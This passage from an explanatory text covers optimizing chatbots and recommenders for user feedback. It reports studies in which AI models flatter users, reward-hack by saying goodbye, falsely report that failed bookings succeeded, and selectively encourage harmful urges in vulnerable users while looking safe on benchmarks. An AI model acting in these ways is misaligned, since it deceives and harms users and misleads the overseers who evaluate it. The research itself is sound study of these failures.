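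The tests before release didn't measure sycophancy and didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. But that test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well on these. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

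OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so the assessment doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The company also says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users' reactions can push a company to fix a bad product, and in this case the correction was quick. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. However, users in the earlier live test had responded well to the same model. The flattery was also blatant, and a milder version might have kept its good ratings without causing enough complaints for OpenAI to withdraw it.

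### Hearts for a chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta on users' approval and measured the side effects. Users of Meta AI can give a reply a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but they weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

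| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so the 16% doesn't measure how many users got worse help. Most of the visible change was in tone, which became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

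The policy's goodbyes were a reward hack. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, so it rewarded the policy for goodbyes. In the worst cases, the most heavily trained version said goodbye on every turn, usually after an unclear message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

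### Do clicks carry real information?

A defender of such training can point out that hearts and clicks aren't arbitrary, and the same study supports this. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Each additional ten percentage points went with 8% higher odds, after adjustment for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings went with 7% lower odds. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

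But none of those ten versions had learned to get more hearts. The correlation shows that the score is informative about policies that ignore it, whereas the goodbyes appeared once a policy was optimizing for it. The comparison of first-day users has a similar limit. People who liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and stayed longer, so getting the same people to give more hearts would not necessarily make them stay longer. Staying active also doesn't mean that a user is benefiting.

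What people click on can also differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a timeline that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Their clicks and replies presumably reflected what held their attention, but that was a poor guide to what they wanted to see.

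Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Asking users what they want therefore solves only part of the problem, because people can also prefer agreement when they answer a survey.

### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rate flattery lower or stop using the product when the flattery is bad for them. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with one of two sets of instructions, which appear in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. With one set, it treated the user's actions as reasonable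 and morally acceptable, and with the other, as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

| Participants' answers | Affirming version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rating of the chatbot's responses | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

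A policy rewarded for ratings or return visits would therefore learn to affirm users. The argument that users leave bad products is weaker here, at least in the short run, because participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. They had not yet seen the consequences. Someone who later loses a friend might then rate the advice lower, but she would first have to connect the loss to the chatbot. That may be hard when the advice seems impartial, and participants called the affirming version objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

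The experiments had no neutral chatbot, which is a significant gap. Part of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them, so the results don't show how much better affirmation would score than ordinary balanced advice. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often interpreted them as agreement. The participants were all in the United States, and the experiments mainly measured their intentions. The conflicts in the live chats were also deliberately ambiguous, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

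Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In cases where Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. These tests date from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They also don't show that training on users' ratings caused the sycophancy, since the models had gone through many kinds of training.

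### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery that works on nearly everyone is at least visible in ordinary conversations. A policy that sees information about each user can instead learn to treat a vulnerable minority differently. Suppose some users are inclined to approve of harmful advice:

| Answer | Approval from vulnerable users | Approval from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 10% |
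| Sound | 30% | 80% |

If the policy can't distinguish vulnerable users from others, harmful advice gets more approval than sound advice only when vulnerable users make up more than 54% of the population. If it can, it gets the most approval by giving harmful advice to vulnerable users and sound advice to everyone else, however few the vulnerable users are. When they make up 2% of users, this raises the overall approval rate from 79.0% to 80.2%, which would look like a small improvement in a live test.

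Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a standard training method can discover such a policy. They began with a small Llama chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely, and then the chatbot had new conversations. There were four settings:

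- In therapy conversations, the user described an urge such as taking drugs and rated the chatbot highly for supporting it. The chatbot learned to encourage these urges.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it.
- In advice conversations, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
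- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixed population. The background information implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It didn't need to be told which users were gullible, because it could learn from other differences between the groups.

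### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, even when these examples made up to three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on published safety benchmarks, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. Treating the removed conversations as negative examples, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls, was not clearly better than discarding them. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and still became plainly harmful.

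In the booking setting, the filter backfired. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, a lie users would soon have discovered, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, and a real user might miss it too.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning didn't prevent the harm. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

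### What simulated users can show

These users were all simulated, and the designers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so we can't infer from the experiments how many real people would rate a chatbot highly for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic.

They reply that the argument holds even if there are only a few such people. Testing it on real users would be expensive and probably unethical, because it would mean deploying a chatbot that might learn to harm them. They point to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings became better at misleading their raters. They also argue that users are easier to exploit than paid annotators, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

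This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Real feedback is also much scarcer than simulated feedback. The average Meta AI user gives hearts to 0.1% of messages. At that rate, if 2% of a chatbot's users were vulnerable, a million messages would contain only about 20 hearts from them. That may be too few for a policy to learn from, especially if the cues differ from person to person, but a billion messages would contain about 20,000.

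### When preferences are part of the state

In the cases so far, the user's wishes stayed the same, and the policy learned which of them to exploit. Over a longer period, the policy's actions may also change those wishes. For example, the meeting assistant might accept so many invitations that the user stops trying to protect her writing time. She would then approve every acceptance, and the assistant would appear to serve her perfectly.

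Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this formally by adding the user's preferences, $\theta$, to the state. (Here $\theta$ can include her beliefs and moods, or anything else that affects how she judges an action.) If her current preferences determine each reward, the best policy satisfies

$$v(s,\theta) = \max_a \Big[\, r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\theta'} p(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\, v(s',\theta') \Big].$$

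The sum gives credit to any action that leads to preferences $\theta'$ under which future rewards are high. In an earlier example, the same calculation protected a tired user because it led the assistant to stop prompting her. Here it can favour actions that make the user easier to please.

In an example from the paper, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them, so the reward for showing them is −100. But exposure turns him into a believer, and each later showing earns +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. Then the total from always showing him conspiracy theories is

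$$-100 + 100\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -100 + \frac{100\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 800. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a policy that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

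A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but not every user. Clickbait brings a high immediate reward but then disappoints users, which lowers later rewards. A policy would keep showing it unless it planned far enough ahead to account for that drop. YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. No setting of $\gamma$ removes every incentive to influence users.

### Hidden incentives to change the audience

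Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a contextual bandit can learn to change its users even though it doesn't plan ahead, depending on how it is trained. A recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its audience or by making that audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the second incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they warn that a change in training can make the learner start to do so.

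Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. At each step the learner can cooperate, which subtracts 0.5 from its current reward but adds 1 to its next one. A learner that counts only the current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training methods it didn't. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. A copy that always cooperates earns 0.5 more per step than one that never does, so the cooperators survive. Cooperation spread even though each copy was still learning only from its current reward.

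In the game, cooperation stands for any action that changes the environment for later gain. The researchers also built a simulated news service in which users became more interested in topics they had seen and stopped visiting if the top story bored them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests shifted further. In a typical run, one type of user eventually made up the whole audience. The researchers designed the simulation so that the audience and its interests could change, so the results show that the training method strengthened these effects, not that they occur on real news sites.

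The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These results complicate the reply that users leave bad products, because departures can improve the measurements. Suppose 50 users click on 20% of stories and another 50 click on 60%, for an average of 40%. If 40 users in the first group leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 53%, although nobody likes the stories any better. The reply holds only if the designers count the people who left. A company that runs several versions of a policy for weeks and keeps whichever has the best figures may be selecting versions that improve their figures by losing users, though Krueger and colleagues didn't test this.

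### Estimating and penalising the change

One response is to predict how a new policy would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this from ordinary logs. A neural network uses the lists each user saw and the items she chose to estimate how her preferences developed. The designers then simulate the same users under the new policy to estimate how their preferences would change.

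To judge a change, they need something to compare it with. They use the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, and the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations, $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$. The second is a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. If $r(u, x)$ is how much a person with preferences $u$ would engage with item $x$, the penalised reward for showing $x_t$ is

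$$r(u_t, x_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0, x_t) + \nu_2\, r(u^{\text{rnd}}_t, x_t),$$

where $u_t$ is what she wants now, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the weight of the other two terms. A policy can therefore no longer do well just by making her like what it shows.

In the simulation, some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a policy could earn more reward by pushing users towards those preferences. The table shows average totals for three policies.

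| Policy | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences formed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy had the highest engagement, but by their original standards its users would have disliked what they were watching. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised policy was trained on all three measures, so its good results on the last two were expected. More usefully, policies trained and compared using only the network's estimates were ranked correctly, although the estimates were too optimistic. For the long-term policy without a penalty, the network estimated engagement of 2.05 under the preferences formed with random recommendations, but the true value was −1.09, so a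 company that relied on this estimate alone might have released the policy.

The simulation can't show whether real recommenders cause such changes. Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. They also acknowledge that the penalty is conservative. It discourages good changes as well as bad ones, such as a growing interest in a subject the user would never have come across at random.

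### Whose preferences should count?

A penalty of this kind needs a standard, and the natural candidates disagree. Before Bob changes, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories. Afterwards he wants it always to show them, and would want that even if he stopped believing. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and found a problem with each:

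| Preferences that score each action | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | Rewards the policy for making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Those she started with | Can stop her from changing her mind, or lead her to something she comes to hate |
| Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still lead to harmful influence |
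| Those she has at the time, if the policy leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Those she has at the time, counting only the next reward | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still push her away from it |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

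Recommenders trained on long-term clicks are closest to the first row. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Rewarding a policy according to a person's initial preferences gives it no direct incentive to change them, but the policy may keep serving those preferences after the person has abandoned them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him because his earlier self would have approved.

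The formula can't determine which changes count as help either. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit someone who hates exercise, starts training with an app's encouragement and comes to love it. Most people would call that good coaching, even though the policy and rewards are the same as in Bob's case. Someone therefore has to judge which changes help the user, using information that isn't in the rewards. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this is possible, because people often manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose wishes are changing.

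## Rewarding later outcomes instead of immediate acceptance

Users often accept things that don't benefit them, so designers can instead reward a policy for later outcomes, such as whether the user comes back or is still satisfied after seeing the result. This can reverse the policy's choices. But later outcomes are harder to learn from, and some are poor measures of benefit.

### When a lower acceptance rate is better

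Suppose an app makes one recommendation a day and has two to choose from. Users accept recommendation A 30% of the time, and 90% of them return the next day. They accept B only 25% of the time, but 95% return. Anyone who fails to return is gone for good. If $p$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ the return rate, the expected number of acceptances over a user's lifetime is

$$p + qp + q^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-q}.$$

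The lifetime total is 0.30/0.10 = 3.0 for A and 0.25/0.05 = 5.0 for B. A policy rewarded for immediate acceptance chooses A, and one rewarded for the lifetime total chooses B. B has the higher total as long as its return rate is above 91.7%, so a return rate less than two percentage points higher than A's is enough to make up for an acceptance rate five points lower.

These totals assume that the app makes the same choice every day, but a learner usually has to estimate the value of one choice at a time. If the app shows B today and A from then on, the expected total is 0.25 + 0.95 × 3.0 = 3.1, only 0.1 more than with A throughout. Individual totals have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a test with the usual statistical standards would need about 16,000 users per group to detect this difference. Detecting the difference in acceptance would take only about 1,250 per group. Measuring the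 totals would also take weeks, because most of the total arrives late.

Real apps are noisier still, since each user sees many recommendations and has many other reasons to return or leave. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare measuring one recommendation's long-term effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a lifetime's health. They add that credit is hard to assign. If someone still listens to a podcast after two months, the reason might be the recommendation that introduced it, later reminders, or a playlist that came before both. Different teams often run these parts of the app, and each team optimises its own immediate results.

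### Splitting long-term value into parts

At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues made the problem smaller by assuming that podcast recommendations help listeners mainly by starting habits. They valued each recommendation by later listening to the same show, and ignored everything else the user went on to do. For a show the user has never tried, the score is

$$P(\text{she tries it}) \times (1 + \text{expected later days of listening}),$$

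with later days counted over about two months. If 10% of users would try one show and then return to it on 2 days, it scores 0.3. If only 6% would try another but they would return on 9 days, it scores 0.6 and ranks higher.

Spotify already had a model for the first factor. The team trained a second model on data from people who had discovered each show at least 60 days earlier, wherever in the app they had found it. This gave it far more data than the recommendations alone. In an illustrative offline experiment, splitting the problem this way reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general method.

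For a show the user already knows, the system has to subtract what would have happened anyway:

$$\big[P(\text{listens} \mid \text{shown}) - P(\text{listens} \mid \text{not shown})\big] \times \big[1 + V_{\text{listens}} - V_{\text{doesn't}}\big],$$

where each $V$ is the expected number of later listening days. Take a daily listener who has an 80% chance of playing the show today with a recommendation and a 78% chance without one. If she can expect 40 later days after listening today and 39.5 after missing a day, the recommendation is worth 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03. Without the subtractions it would score 0.8 × 41 = 32.8, and the app would keep recommending what she was about to play. For new shows the subtracted terms are close to zero, because people rarely discover a particular show by themselves on a particular day.

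In the first live test, each user saw one recommended show on the home page, and the team followed listening for 60 days. The new policy led fewer people to try the recommended show than a policy that maximised the chance of a first listen, but it increased minutes spent on the show by 81% and days of listening by 32%. These figures cover the 63% of users for whom the tested policies didn't all choose the same show. The test also supported one of the method's main assumptions, that people who find a show through a recommendation stick with it about as well as people who find it in other ways.

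A nine-week test changed the order of a whole row of recommendations. In the eighth week, total podcast listening in the app was 1.7% higher. This suggests more strongly than the 81% figure does that the recommended shows weren't just replacing other podcasts. The share of users who had found at least one lasting new show rose by 5.4%. The gain in listening took weeks to reach its full size, so a short test would have underestimated it.

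The method's theory assumes that users leave the app at random, regardless of what it recommends. The method can prefer a podcast that people stick with, but it doesn't reward a recommendation for keeping a user who would otherwise have left, or penalize one that annoys someone into closing the app.

### Learning from the first few days

Waiting 60 days also leaves the system with no information specific to a new show for its first two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) shortened the wait by using each listener's record as it fills in. The final total is much easier to predict after ten days than on day one.

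The prediction uses Bayes' rule and starts from how earlier shows performed. A simplified version has one early signal, the number of days a listener returns in the first ten, and one late outcome, the number in 60. Suppose that earlier shows averaged $\mu_E$ on the early signal and $\mu_L$ on the late one, with standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_L$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. If $n$ listeners to a new show average $\bar e$ early return days, and individual listeners vary around their show's average with variance $v$, the updated estimate of the late outcome is

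$$\mu_L + \frac{\rho\,\sigma_L\,\sigma_E}{\sigma_E^2 + v/n}\,(\bar e - \mu_E).$$

Suppose earlier shows averaged 1 early day and 3 late ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, a correlation of 0.8, and $v = 2.25$. A new show averages 1.6 early days. The estimate of its late days rises from 3 to about 3.8 with 10 listeners and to 4.3 with 100. The uncertainty falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and then to just under 1. More listeners can't bring it below 0.9, because the early signal doesn't fully determine the late one. The real system does the same calculation for all 60 days together, so each new day of data improves the estimate.

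In their bandit algorithm, Zhang and colleagues combined these estimates with Thompson sampling. They simulated it with the listening records of 200 Spotify podcasts and compared it with three other learners:

- One used only whether the listener returned on the second day. It kept making costly choices, because an early return was a poor guide to lasting interest.
- One waited for the full 60-day result. It did about as badly as the first until day 60, and then improved.
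- One saw all 60 days at once, which is impossible in practice. The new algorithm did only slightly worse.

When the simulation replaced the oldest show with a new one every day, the learner that waited never caught up because most shows were gone before it could judge them. The new algorithm's losses were less than half those of either realistic alternative. But when it started without information from the earlier shows, it did about as badly as the learner that waited.

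The live test lasted two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group already had Maystre and colleagues' system, so the test measured the value of early information rather than of long-term rewards in general. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation seen rose by nearly 30%, and 60-day listening per recommendation rose by more than 50%. Across all shows in that row, minutes rose by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify ranked shows by their estimated value and didn't explore deliberately, so these results are evidence for the predictions but not for the bandit algorithm. The results also include only listening that followed directly from the recommendations.

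### Choosing which early signals to trust

Podcasts have a convenient early signal because the first ten days of listening count toward the 60-day total, but designers of other products have to find one. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for early signals at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people became that active.

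Several popular signals were misleading. People who clicked on more pins were more likely to become regular users, but largely because they had seen more pins. When the team measured clicks relative to the number of pins seen and the person's own recent habits, people who clicked more were less likely to become regular users. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs under both measures.

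Pinterest then added rewards for deeper browsing, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1%. Pinterest had chosen the signals using only correlations, so this live result matters more than the original analysis.

Another of its rewards penalised pins that people opened and left within a second. Average results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less. For them, even a view of less than a second could lead to something useful. Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to half a second for these users and kept it at one second for regular users. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups.

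### Return visits as the reward

A more direct approach is to reward the return itself. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy at Kuaishou to minimise the time between a user's visits. The policy doesn't pick videos one by one. Eight existing models predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments, and the policy sets the weight of each prediction in the final ranking. If $T_i$ is the gap after visit $i$, the policy minimises

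$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots,$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. The discount applies only between visits. Discounting every request within a visit as well would have made later gaps almost irrelevant.

The team had to deal with three problems:

- Much of the gap has nothing to do with the recommendations, so the software divides it by a prediction. If a heavy user whom it expects back in 3 hours returns after 6, she scores 2. If a light user whom it expects in 48 hours returns after 36, he scores 0.75, which is better because lower is better. Raw hours would have ranked them the other way round. The score stops at 3, so that one long absence can't dominate.
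- Heavy users return often and supply most of the data, so the team trained separate policies for more and less active users.
- The reward arrives hours or days late, when the policy may already have changed. Training gives less weight to actions that the new policy has become much more likely to take than the old one was. It also uses watch time and interactions as an additional, immediate reward.

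In a live test against a standard method of tuning the weights, the gains grew slowly for 80 days and then quickly. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. Small gains in retention compound, so in the example with recommendation A, raising the return rate from 90% to 90.05% lengthens the average user's lifetime by about 0.5%. Because the policy also received immediate rewards, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding returns.

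Later work at Kuaishou had to learn from even scarcer rewards. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded lasting relationships between viewers and video creators, which raised user satisfaction and the platform's profits in live tests. The main obstacle was missing data. Viewers sent a gift in only about 0.01% of cases, so the system learned partly from clicks, about 300 times as common. The system could link one interaction with a creator to the next in only 47% of cases, so another model predicted the missing state.

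Rewards that stop at the end of a visit can produce much larger gains. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy in a simulator to improve whole visits to a video platform. In a live test, the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. This count is far easier to raise than retention, and it doesn't measure whether people came back.

### Counting the burden of each prompt

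In health apps, the later harm of an action is often easier to see than its later benefit, because people stop responding to prompts. In the first study of HeartSteps, an app that suggests taking a walk, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. At each of five times a day, it had a 30% chance of sending a suggestion. Because the suggestions were sent at random, the researchers could compare the half-hours that followed a suggestion with those that didn't. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence that the suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. After many recent suggestions, a new one also seemed to have less effect, and later activity was lower.

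For the next trial, a 90-day study of people with mildly raised blood pressure, they designed a learner that keeps track of this burden in a single number, the dosage:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app has sent a message since time } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. If the app sent a suggestion at every decision, the dosage would approach 20. At the first study's rate of 30%, the dosage would average about 6.

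The reward is the logarithm of the user's steps in the next 30 minutes. Each night the software estimates how much a suggestion at each dosage would reduce later rewards. This delayed-effect term is

$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[H(x, \text{silence}) - H(x, \text{suggestion})\big],$$

where $H$ is the expected total of future rewards. The app should send a suggestion only if the immediate benefit is larger than $\eta$. In the earlier example of the office worker who tires of prompts, $\eta$ is 0.27, which is more than the 0.1 that a prompt brings when she is tired. A contextual bandit sets $\eta$ to zero.

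HeartSteps's estimate of the immediate benefit is uncertain, so the app sets the probability of sending a suggestion to the probability that the benefit exceeds $\eta$. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If $\eta$ is zero, the probability is 84%, and if $\eta$ is 0.15, it is 31%. The designers keep the probability between 10% and 80% whenever a suggestion is appropriate, and at zero when it isn't, for example when the user may be driving. These limits keep the app exploring and let researchers use the data later to evaluate other policies.

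The planning model is deliberately crude. It assumes a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, and that every message is equally burdensome, however well timed. Liao and colleagues accepted these assumptions because a 90-day trial with five decisions a day gives at most 450 data points per person, too few to learn a detailed model of how each user changes.

*Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project on toothbrushing that includes the burden of prompts in the reward. The reward is the quality of brushing minus two penalties, one for prompting someone who already brushes well and has had many recent prompts, and another for prompting anyone who has had very many. The policy can then be a simple bandit, but the designers have to choose the size of the penalties, whereas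 HeartSteps estimates the delayed negative effect of prompts from data.

### Judging advice after the result is known

Chatbot users usually rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rating comes after the consequences. In one setting, a customer asks a shopping assistant for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant may not know whether the product has it. Assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to give customers a false impression of what they were buying, and their ratings rose while the purchases got worse.

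Suppose 30% of the televisions in a shop have the feature a customer needs. Right after the conversation, she might rate "yes, this one has it" at 0.9 and "I can't confirm that" at 0.6. If she buys a television because of the first answer and rates that answer after plugging the television in, at +1 if it has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, the average rating falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The honest answer then scores higher as long as it doesn't lead to a bad purchase.

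Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the researchers simulated them. A language model played the customer and rated the assistant only after seeing how the purchase turned out. In an online study with real people, assistants trained this way helped participants achieve their goals more often, and satisfied them more, than assistants trained on immediate ratings. The researchers argue that the method can work even when the AI model itself simulates the outcome, because the rating no longer depends on what the assistant has led the customer to expect. But a simulation can only reveal harms that it includes, and simulating whether a user will regret advice about a quarrel a year later is much harder than checking whether a television has a feature.

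*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, applies a similar idea to whole conversations. For each possible reply, the software simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user. It then scores the conversation on the quality of the result, the effort it took, and how well the chatbot engaged the user. A clarifying question isn't rewarded by itself, but it is rewarded if it leads to a better document. This is one way to solve Composer's problem with needless questions, because they make the conversation longer without improving the result.

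On tests that included writing documents with a simulated user, task performance was on average 18.5% higher than for the comparison models. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The drop in time suggests that the chatbot hadn't merely learned to keep people talking. But participants rated a single session, so the study can't show whether they were happy with their documents later.

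### When coming back isn't a benefit

Rewarding return visits has a more basic flaw, because people return to things that don't help them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair a relationship. People also return out of habit or dependence on the product.

A good product should sometimes lose users because it has solved their problem. For example, two apps might give advice to people who sleep badly. Users of the first accept 60% of its advice, and 80% return each day, because those who start sleeping well no longer need it. Users of the second accept 50%, and 95% return, because it soothes them without solving the problem. By the formula at the start of this section, the first app earns 0.6/0.2 = 3 acceptances per user and the second earns 0.5/0.05 = 10. A policy rewarded for lifetime acceptances would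 therefore learn to soothe users instead of helping them sleep.

What the later outcome measures therefore matters, as well as when it arrives. HeartSteps counts steps, which the user takes whether or not she opens the app. The decision-support experiments of Buçinca and colleagues rewarded correct answers given without help, which a user can't produce by depending on the assistant. Podcast listening and visits to Kuaishou, by contrast, take place inside the product. Listening may be a reasonable measure for entertainment, since people came to listen, but it can't distinguish a show someone values from one she can't stop playing.

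A longer horizon also increases the policy's incentive to influence the user, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed. Spotify's formula limits this incentive by crediting a recommendation only for later listening to the same show, but it still favours habit-forming shows, regardless of why they are habit-forming.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get far-sighted behaviour without training the policy on what happens later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, either a person or another model, looks at each proposed action and predicts whether it will be good in the long run. The policy then maximises

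$$r(s_t, a_t) + \text{approval}(s_t, a_t)$$

for the current step only. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the discounted rewards that actually follow.

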